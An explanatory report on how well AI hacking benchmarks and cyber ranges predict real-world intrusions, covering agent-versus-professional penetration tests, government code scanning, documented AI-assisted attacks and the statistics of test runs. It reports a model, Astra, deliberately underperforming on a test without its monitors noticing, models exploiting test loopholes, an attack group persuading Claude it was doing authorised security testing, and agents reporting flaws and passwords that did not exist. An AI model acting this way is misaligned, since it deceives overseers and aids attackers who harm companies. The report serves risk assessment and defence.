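Irregular works for AI developers and tested Astra together with OpenAI. This gives it a reason to please its customers, but it may also benefit from making AI hacking sound dangerous, since that increases demand for its tests. Irregular withholds details of the new flaws because some may still be present in systems people use. This is responsible, but it leaves outsiders with less to check.

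*MobileCybench* (2026) is more open. It releases 13 environments built from open-source applications, along with 495 automated checks for flaws. Building and running the benchmark revealed 23 previously unreported flaws, and the applications' maintainers have so far given 6 of them entries in the public catalogue. This supports Irregular's finding that a laboratory test can turn up flaws in real software.

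### Agents and professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a network that people were using. A large research university let the researchers attack its computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for flaws, and ran six existing agents and two versions of their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. The professionals and agents all had accounts with a student's permissions.

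In ARTEMIS, a supervising model hands tasks to other agents and keeps notes, and a separate component tries to confirm each flaw before reporting it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours to make the comparison with people fairer. Each flaw earned points for its severity and the technical skill it required, but fewer if the participant had confirmed it without exploiting it.

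| Participant | Flaws reported | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

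The better version of ARTEMIS found nine valid flaws and beat nine of the ten professionals. The three agents missing from the table found nothing. One got stuck while exploring the network. The other two refused the task, so their scores of zero don't measure how well they could hack. ARTEMIS used the same models without a refusal.

False reports were the agents' most obvious weakness. Eight of the ten professionals made none, while five of the 11 reports from ARTEMIS with GPT-5 were wrong. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login with a default password because the server had replied "200 OK". The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

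ARTEMIS worked through typed commands and had trouble with graphical interfaces. It missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found through a web page. But it broke into an old server that none of them breached, because their browsers wouldn't open the server's outdated page and ARTEMIS didn't need a browser.

The researchers later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that it had missed but people had found. With the hints, it found each flaw at least once, which suggests that it had more trouble noticing flaws than exploiting them. Older models on CyberGym-E2E had the same difficulty.

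Lin and colleagues emphasise that ARTEMIS can cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version, which used GPT-5, found six valid flaws, while the version that came second overall cost $59 an hour. At these rates, ten hours of work cost about $30 per valid flaw for the cheaper version, $66 for the better one and $46 for the best professional. The agents' costs exclude the researcher who watched every session and the IT worker who monitored the network.

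### How the university test differed from an attack

The university's IT staff knew about the test. When security systems flagged an action that would normally have been blocked, staff approved it by hand. This made the test considerably easier than a real attack and means the results can't show whether an agent would have stayed unnoticed or kept its access.

Other rules made the test harder. Participants couldn't deceive anyone, damage anything or touch systems outside the agreed list. They also had only ten hours of active work over four days of access. An ordinary penetration test takes one or two weeks, and Tollgate's attackers have no time limit.

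The participants also had a different aim from a criminal gang. They collected flaws and earned more points for technically difficult ones, whereas a gang wants the customer contracts and would readily use a default password to get them. Participants' rankings in the contest therefore may not reflect how good they would be at stealing data.

Each agent also ran only once, on one network, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small for proper statistical tests. The models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

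The comparison with puzzle scores is less dated. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 45.9% of the puzzles in the CyAgent scaffold and 48.6% in ARTEMIS, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 19.4 in CyAgent and 53.2 in ARTEMIS. CyAgent ended its own run in under two hours, while ARTEMIS kept going. CTF puzzles rarely expose this difference in persistence because an agent that can solve one often does so quickly.

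Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35% on Cybench in the CyAgent scaffold, below GPT-5, but did slightly better than GPT-5 on the university network. That small reversal could easily be luck. The gap between 19.4 and 53.2 is harder to attribute to luck, yet someone choosing between the two scaffolds by their Cybench scores would have had almost no reason to prefer ARTEMIS.

### Looking for flaws in government code

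In June 2026 the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* described a trial in which staff used AI models to search the government's public code for flaws. Teams met every week for a month and could build whatever tools they liked. One team passed each piece of code through six AI stages, each challenging the one before, and then a person checked the result.

The teams identified 407 flaws and weaknesses across nine organisations for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. Some would have let an outsider get past a login, see private data or run code on a government system. In one case, the outsider would only have had to post a specially written comment on a public code page. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

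This is good evidence that models can find serious, unplanted flaws in important software, but it is weaker evidence about break-ins. The models could read the source code, which outsiders often can't do with a company's software. People guided the search and threw out false alarms. Other protections already covered some of the flaws, and nobody had to use one to reach a goal inside a network. The government didn't publish how many false alarms the teams discarded, so we can't compare the models' accuracy with ARTEMIS's.

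The trial's organisers concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how teams used it, and that many models near the frontier scan code about equally well in a well-designed system. If so, a higher hacking score may make little difference to such scanning, though it can matter a great deal for an agent working alone, as it did on Zero Energy.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

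In real attacks, nobody sets the rules or records the results for researchers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is still one of the most detailed accounts, partly because the company could see what the attackers had asked its model to do. The report attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

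Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude searched for flaws, wrote attacks, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. The operators chose the targets and persuaded Claude that it was helping a security company test its customers' defences. They also decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

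PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that outsiders were sceptical of the 80-90% estimate. The figure depends on how work is measured. Choosing a target might take a person five minutes, which is very little of the work measured by time, but it is one of the most important decisions. Test designers usually choose the target for the agent too, so cyber ranges resemble the campaign in this respect.

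Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. ARTEMIS had a similar problem on the university network. A CTF score would not have revealed either problem, because wrong answers don't lower it.

The campaign relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools. An agent that could run existing tools against many targets at once could be useful to a spy agency even if, unlike the Astra models on Zero Energy, it could not invent a new attack.

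### The best-documented cases of 2026

Many of the 2026 cases relied on skills that hacking tests barely cover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking spy who targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The spy gained access mainly through phishing that abused the normal sign-in process for cloud email. The spy's AI agents also tested the malware against security products and, if it was detected, modified and rebuilt it until it no longer was. A range with no employees and nobody watching the alerts would have tested neither the phishing nor the evasion.

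Another set of cases involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. After breaking into a software provider, one of them took sign-in tokens belonging to more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Zero Energy had no cloud services, so its results are of little help in predicting such an attack.

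Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and attributes this partly to their safeguards. The attackers it caught had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Attackers can therefore do serious harm with a model even if others score much higher on hacking tests.

Google reported a more automated attack in November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) summarises the case from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The attackers' system compared popular software before and after each security update, worked out what the update had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it at targets that had not yet updated. The stolen data appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites. Google believes this was the first attack with no human involved at any stage of the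 intrusion, although people had built and started the system.

Tests on known flaws, such as CyberGym, resemble this attack more closely than ranges do, since the update shows where the flaw is. The system was also noisy and left plenty of traces, but noise and failed attacks matter less to attackers who can try thousands of websites and don't care which ones they get into. On 21 October, updates fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, and hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days. Google judged that AI had probably written most of them, and most didn't work.

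Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reports that attackers targeted more than 1,200 websites and breached more than 100 companies, with some break-ins costing about $50. Unusually, it gives the number of targets as well as the number of victims. These figures imply a success rate of roughly 8%, though they mix websites with companies, and Beinsure, an insurance news site, is not the original source. An 8% score on a benchmark would look weak, but with this many targets it was enough to produce about a hundred victims.

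Other cases are less useful so far. *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an agent that got into a Spanish company's files, but investigators were still working on the case in September. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers three campaigns that the security company TrendAI analysed. The headline count of agents doesn't measure ability, since one good agent may achieve more than 44 poor ones.

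### Which attacks become known

The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland had confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents, four of which succeeded. That 80% success rate is ten times the rate in Beinsure's report. Companies are more likely to investigate and report a theft than an attempt their firewall blocked, so the higher rate may not mean that Swiss organisations are easier to break into.

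Suppose agents attack 1,000 companies and get into 100 of them. If 30% of the successful attacks become known but only 1% of the failures do, the public hears about 30 successes and 9 failures. The apparent success rate is 77%, although the real rate is 10%.

The records can also be biased in the opposite direction, towards clumsy attackers, because they are easier to catch. An agent that breaks in quietly may never appear in them. AI developers instead find attacks by looking for suspicious use of their models, and can stop an attack before it succeeds. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts. Such data can include failed attacks, but not attackers who evaded the safeguards or used another company's model.

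Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, introduced *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks for which the evidence is often thin. By 17 November, the list had 289 entries going back to 2023, but only 57 were backed by two or more independent publishers. It rates the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, strong in 110 and suspected in 33. It also includes frauds with cloned voices and fake video calls, which have little to do with breaking into networks.

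In every 2024 entry, AI only assisted a person. It carried out at least part of the attack itself in 13 of the 80 entries for 2025 and 79 of the 177 for 2026. This increase fits the rise in test scores, but AI hacking also got much more news coverage over the same period, and security companies had more reason to look for it. According to the site, it counts published reports, which "is not the same as what happened".

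It can also be hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. An AI developer can check its own logs, but a victim sees only the commands and programs that reached its machines, so investigators have to infer AI use from clues such as the style of the code. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, for example, Google says it "believes" that an attacker used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. Models that attackers run on their own computers leave no logs with a developer, and the system in Google's November case used some such models.

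The label "AI-assisted" may also be losing its meaning. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the view that all cyberattackers can now be assumed to use AI somehow. The label would then cover both a gang that used a chatbot to correct the spelling in its ransom note and one whose AI agents carried out the whole break-in. To compare incidents with tests, researchers need to know which steps the AI carried out. They knew this for the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 because OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, but few victims of ordinary attacks see the attacker's transcripts.

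### Do higher scores predict more break-ins?

None of these studies or reports measures whether models with higher benchmark scores succeed more often in real attacks. Lin and colleagues come closest, but they report both a Cybench score and a result on the university network for only three combinations of model and scaffold. These results suggest that the scaffold can matter more than the Cybench score, but three combinations are far too few to estimate a correlation.

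Other comparisons are more encouraging but just as small. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 both on CyberGym and at finding new flaws in current software, and Astra beat Sol on both Irregular's small tasks and its real systems. But with only two models, the same one would win both comparisons half the time by chance. Anthropic has also pointed out that its evaluations showed its models' hacking abilities doubling in six months while real attackers were making more use of AI. Both could increase together even if scores were useless for telling one model from another.

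It is hard to judge models' hacking skill from incident records. Only 119 of the 289 entries in *AI Hacking Incidents* name the model, and attackers choose models for their price, availability and weak safeguards as well as their skill. A cheap model with weak safeguards could appear in more attacks than a more skilled model that refuses to help.

A direct study of whether benchmark scores predict break-ins would have to run many models, with the same scaffold and budget, against a varied group of consenting real companies. With ten models, the correlation would have to be above about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could miss a moderate relationship. The companies would also have to leave the flaws found by the first model unfixed until all ten had attacked, and few would want to wait that long.

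## What a test result can and cannot support

Until someone runs such a study, claims about what a model could do to a real company have to rest on test results. Bolder claims need more support beyond the score. The table lists the claims people make after a test, from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | What it needs besides the score |
|---|---|
| The model did this here | A record of the run that someone has checked for cheating |
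| It would do so again here | Enough separate runs under the same conditions |
| It does this better than another model | Enough runs of both models, with the same budget and tools |
| It could break into a certain kind of real network | Tests on several networks of that kind, and no missing obstacle that would have stopped the model |
| It could not break into them | A serious effort to make it succeed, at tasks that are possible |
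| Attacks will rise by a certain amount | Data on how many attackers there are, what they choose to do and how defenders respond |

A model can get full marks on ExploitBench without building an attack from the flaw it was given. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task, GPT-6 Astra could not build a working attack from the browser flaw in the task description. It then recalled a different flaw and used that one to take control of the program. ExploitBench gives full marks for taking control by any route, but the same run would have scored nothing on ExploitGym, where a second model checks that the attack used the intended flaw.

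### Twelve runs on one network

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are strong evidence that it would succeed there again. If its true success rate on that network is p, and the runs don't affect each other, the chance of 12 straight successes is p^12. This falls below 5% when p is less than 0.05^(1/12), or about 0.78, so we can be 95% confident that the success rate is above about 78%. For GPT-6 Astra, with 11 successes in 11 completed runs, the bound is 76%. It drops to 66% if we count the run cut short by a technical fault as a failure.

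AISI would need 59 successes in a row to raise the bound to 95%. Those runs would cost about $10,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success. The result would be of little use to Tollgate, which needs evidence about networks other than Zero Energy.

The same formula works for networks. Suppose AISI had drawn Zero Energy at random from all the well-protected company networks in Britain. The model broke into one network out of one, so the exponent is 1 instead of 12, and the bound is only 5%. Another thousand runs on Zero Energy would not change that. If the model broke into five out of five different networks, the bound would rise to 55%, and with 14 out of 14 it would rise to 81%.

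AISI built Zero Energy and tried to make it hard to break into, rather than choosing a network at random. If it is harder to break into than most real networks, the true share is probably far above 5%. But that conclusion depends on comparing Zero Energy's protections with those of real companies, and running the test more times cannot replace that comparison.

### Telling two models apart

Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and by one count GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. These results don't show which model is better. If two equally good models had five successes between them in 20 runs, a 3–2 split would be the most likely result. The 95% confidence intervals also largely overlap, at about 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview and 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5.

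If two models are each run ten times and one succeeds twice, the other would need at least 8 successes for a standard significance test to tell them apart. If the true success rates were 30% and 20%, testers would need nearly 300 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would rarely have good reason to pay for that many, since a gang that can afford several runs would be dangerous with either model.

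Large differences between models take far fewer runs to detect than small ones. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy in all 12 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even if Sol had been run only twice, two failures would make luck an unlikely explanation for the difference.

That still shows only that Astra is better at Zero Energy. A claim about hacking in general needs results from many different tasks. On the 226 real-system challenges in FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 percentage points more than Sol, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 31 points. Irregular also ran both models on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once and Sol solved six, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Their average success rates across runs were 59% and 27%, so a headline could report Astra's result as either 90% or 59%.

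### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model breaks into a network once, it can do so, at least under those conditions. A failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill, because it may have run out of tokens or spent its time on a task with no solution.

Failures are even weaker evidence when there are few runs. If a model fails in 12 runs out of 12, its success rate is below 22% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as before. A gang that can try many companies could still do a lot of harm with a success rate under 22%. Testers would need 299 failures in a row to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%.

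KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes AISI's description of its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI has good grounds for saying so because, as Zorz notes, better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could all have improved the results. But the findings are a floor only for what the models can do on that network. The success rate could be much lower than on the range at a company whose security team locks stolen accounts within an hour.

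A success therefore supports a conclusion about real attacks only if the test was not easier in a way that affected the result. Testers can sometimes check this by removing the shortcut and trying again. OpenAI asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turn them into an attack. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They told Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours, which showed that its success did not depend on the missing protections.

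AISI could do the same with Zero Energy by correcting the router and running the Astra models again. Until then, the router error is a fair objection to any claim that the models could have got in from outside.

### Arguing that a model is not able to

Developers sometimes need to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to do this for hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable.

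Their argument starts from risk models, descriptions of how the AI model could lead to serious harm. For example, a gang of beginners might use it to hold companies like Tollgate to ransom. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer derives proxy tasks from the risk model, such as taking over a practice server with a known flaw. The developer then fixes the test settings, including the tools and the budget, and runs the tests. If the AI model fails the proxy tasks, the developer argues that it would also fail at a real attack.

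Any step in the argument can fail. The list of risk models may leave out a route, such as tricking the help desk, and the budget may be smaller than a gang's. But the step from proxy task to real attack is the one that gets weaker as models improve. It works well when the proxy is clearly easier than the attack. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges. It solved 8 of the 10 easiest, 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that it could not carry out a complete attack or give much help with a serious one. That was reasonable, because attacking a real company would have required much more than those challenges did.

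Newer models now pass hacking tests that earlier models failed. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview, tested a year later, succeeded at them 73% of the time. Once a model passes the tasks used as a proxy for real attacks, the developer has to find harder ones. OpenAI retired its in-house capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench for this reason.

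If a proxy is made hard enough, it is no longer easier than the real attack. A model that fails on Zero Energy, for example, might still break into a less secure company such as Tollgate. So the more a test challenges strong models, the less a failure on it can reassure an ordinary company.

A strong model might also fail on purpose. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it was able to do badly on a test deliberately without the monitors noticing. Astra's high hacking scores don't come from holding back, but a low score from a later model would need more checking than one from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

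The inability argument for Astra failed before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. It did not say that Astra had reached that level until 1 September, 25 days later. In the meantime, it treated the doubt as reason enough to pause internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. That seems right, since waiting for proof would have left a possibly dangerous model under the old controls.

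### What the "Critical" rating rests on

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) makes the case for the rating. The public benchmarks add little to that case, partly because of the doubts about memorised flaws. The company's expert-led tests are much better evidence. Astra had the targets' source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents, but the supervising experts could not give it ideas or tell it where to look. Besides the browser attack, it found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to go from an ordinary user's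 permissions to full control.

These were real, widely used products, so the usual objection to simulated targets does not apply. It is less clear whether they amount to "many" systems. Astra also succeeded on 10 of 22 targets in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench test, while Sol succeeded on one. All but one of the flaws in that test were previously unknown, but OpenAI describes the targets as a first layer of defence, with stronger barriers behind them.

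Irregular's results are the main reason to doubt that "Critical" means Astra can break into any well-protected system it is pointed at. Astra made no successful attack on a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven Elite challenges. These results don't refute OpenAI's result, however. Zero out of seven is compatible with a success rate of up to 35%, some of the seven challenges may be impossible, and one successful attack on a hardened browser is enough to show that the model is capable of such attacks.

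The expert-led tests do not amount to a break-in at a company either. The browser attack works only when someone opens a malicious file, and the operating-system attack needs an account on the machine. Zero Energy is closer to OpenAI's second condition, because the models received only a goal and had to invent their methods. Constantin reports that AISI thinks its results support the "Critical" rating for both Astra models. For GPT-6 Astra, this support came three months after the rating, from testers who had not made the original decision. It is still debatable whether the network counts as hardened.

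The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that thresholds for hacking risk can be difficult to set and evaluate, and that developers must also weigh the benefits for defenders. OpenAI uses a model's hacking-risk rating to decide which safeguards the model needs, and the evidence is strong enough for that purpose. Rating a harmless model "Critical" wastes time and money, but missing a dangerous one could do other people far more harm. A company estimating its own chance of a break-in would need different evidence.

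### From one range to British networks

On the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC concluded from them that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some real UK enterprise networks, as quoted by KBY Technologies. It considered networks most exposed if they don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework.

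The first of the three premises this conclusion needs is that the models can break into Zero Energy reliably, which the runs support well. The second is that many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy. That is plausible, since Zero Energy followed much of the standard advice on defence and the NCSC had helped review its design. Verizon's figures on slow patching suggest that many companies don't follow that advice.

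The remaining premise, that a network with weaker overall protection is also easier for these particular models to attack, is less certain. Tollgate may have worse protection than Zero Energy but a correctly configured router. However, the models found Zero Energy's weakness without being told about it, and a company with poor security probably has several other weaknesses for them to find.

In AISI's test on a copy of its own research platform, one model chained five steps to reach other users' data. Nobody had planted that route either, and AISI says its engineers found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The result makes it less likely that Zero Energy was a fluke, but it provides little evidence about getting in from outside, because the model began with an ordinary researcher's access.

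Another possible objection is that nobody was defending the range. The NCSC partly accepts this objection because it expects such attacks to be detectable. But detection only helps companies that respond in time, which Tollgate probably wouldn't do.

Another objection is that AISI switched off the safeguards, so most attackers can't use the models in this form. The NCSC answers that open-weight models, whose users can remove any safeguards, will probably reach a similar level during 2027. This forecast relies on AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best models by four to six months. The forecast is reasonable, but it assumes this trend will continue. When AISI measured the gap earlier in 2026, it cautioned that the result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in ability.

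The NCSC's claim is modest enough to remain true despite all of these objections. "A proportion" could mean 1% of networks or 60%, and KBY Technologies reports that the centre warned against treating the results as proof that AI can already break into well-defended organisations at will. If anything, the claim is too cautious. Attackers using weaker models had already broken into real companies in 2026, so it is close to certain that the newest models could break into some British networks. Tollgate would like to know how large the proportion is, but a test on one cyber range can't show that. The NCSC's advice to take systems off the internet where possible and patch the rest within hours makes sense whatever the figure.

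### What changed during 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, gave reasons for caution in applying test results to the real world. It described the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that they did well at some difficult tasks but struggled with simpler ones, such as recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Such a model could score well on short hacking puzzles and still fail at an intrusion lasting many hours.

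Within two months, the concern that models lose track of long attacks had weakened, because Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones. By December, GPT-6 Astra was working on Zero Energy for a median of almost 43 hours per success, and both Astra models were repairing their own tools when the tools broke. That concern is no longer a good general reason to discount the best models' scores.

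Bengio and colleagues also warned in the report that models were increasingly able to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. That warning has held up better, and AISI's July findings on cheating fit it. The results since February do not show whether success on an undefended range carries over to a company with a competent security team, because nobody has published a test of the strongest models against one.

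### From scores to numbers of attacks

Claims about how much attacks will rise are the hardest to support from test results. Siddik reviews several measures of hacking ability and warns against combining them into a single trend or using them to estimate how likely an incident is. A score measures what a model can do, but the number of attacks also depends on how people choose to use it.

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind try to close part of this gap with a fixed set of seven typical attack patterns, chosen for their likelihood and impact. For each stage of each pattern, they consider how much time, effort and knowledge a human attacker needs, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. They then test models on the demanding stages to see where AI could make attacks much easier.

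Suppose a gang spends 100 hours attacking Tollgate: 2 writing phishing emails, 18 getting a foothold, 60 moving through the network, and 20 stealing and encrypting the files. A model that writes the emails instantly saves the gang 2 hours, while one that cuts the work inside the network by 90% saves 54. The two models could have the same average score across a set of tests, but only the second would make many more attacks worth attempting.

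This approach improves on reporting an average score, and it also shows defenders which stages to protect. But when one stage starts to take much less effort, attackers may switch to kinds of attack that used to take too much effort to appear in the set of test attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to update the set to account for this, but updates based on past attacks will always be somewhat late.

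Lower costs still have to be turned into a number of attacks. A very simple risk model multiplies three quantities:

successful attacks = number of gangs × attempts per gang × success rate

The same test result is compatible with very different increases in real break-ins. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 gangs each attack 40 companies a year and succeed 5% of the time, causing 100 break-ins. A new model then doubles the success rate in tests. If it also doubles the success rate in real attacks, and the lower cost of attacks attracts 10 more gangs and lets each gang attack 200 companies a year, break-ins rise twelvefold, to 1,200. If companies respond by patching faster, so that the success rate stays at 5%, and 10 more gangs still join but each gang attacks only 50 companies, break-ins rise by 50%, to 150.

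Experts can estimate the three missing quantities, but multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of nearly seven. An estimate like that can still help a government compare policies, provided the government publishes the range and the assumptions along with the central figure.

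Official forecasts mostly give the direction of change but not its size. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC's view that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. Neither forecast depends much on a particular test score, which makes them less likely to be wrong but also less useful for planning.

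It can be hard to tell afterwards whether such a forecast was right. ISMS.online quotes an earlier assessment in which the NCSC called a "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber-attack" unlikely before 2027. The automated attack that Google reported in November 2026 relied on flaws that software makers had already fixed, so it may not count as advanced. Even an attack that clearly fit the description would not have proved the forecast wrong, because the NCSC had only called one unlikely.

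### Putting a result into words

Many of these mistakes occur when writers leave out a test's conditions or treat every flaw in the test as a reason to ignore it.

| Result | Claims too much | Claims too little | Fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs | "AI can now break into any company in 15 hours." | "Nobody was defending the network, so the result is irrelevant to real companies." | "With safeguards off and nobody responding to alerts, the model reliably broke into one fairly secure simulated network. It could probably break into some real networks with weaker protection." |
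| GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy | "Sol can't break into a well-protected network." | "A failed test is worthless." | "Sol did not get in under conditions where two newer models did. A larger budget or different prompts might have changed that." |
| Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 | "Mythos Preview is the better hacker." | "The two models are equally good." | "Both models can complete this attack, and ten runs each are too few to rank them." |
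| GPT-6 Astra attacked a hardened browser and operating system | "No software is safe from Astra." | "It was only a laboratory test." | "Given source code and up to 41 hours, Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in two widely used products. It failed against other hardened targets." |
| Test scores rose sharply during 2026 | "Attacks will double next year." | "We can't say anything about future attacks." | "Some attacks will probably become cheaper and faster. The scores alone can't tell us how many more there will be." |
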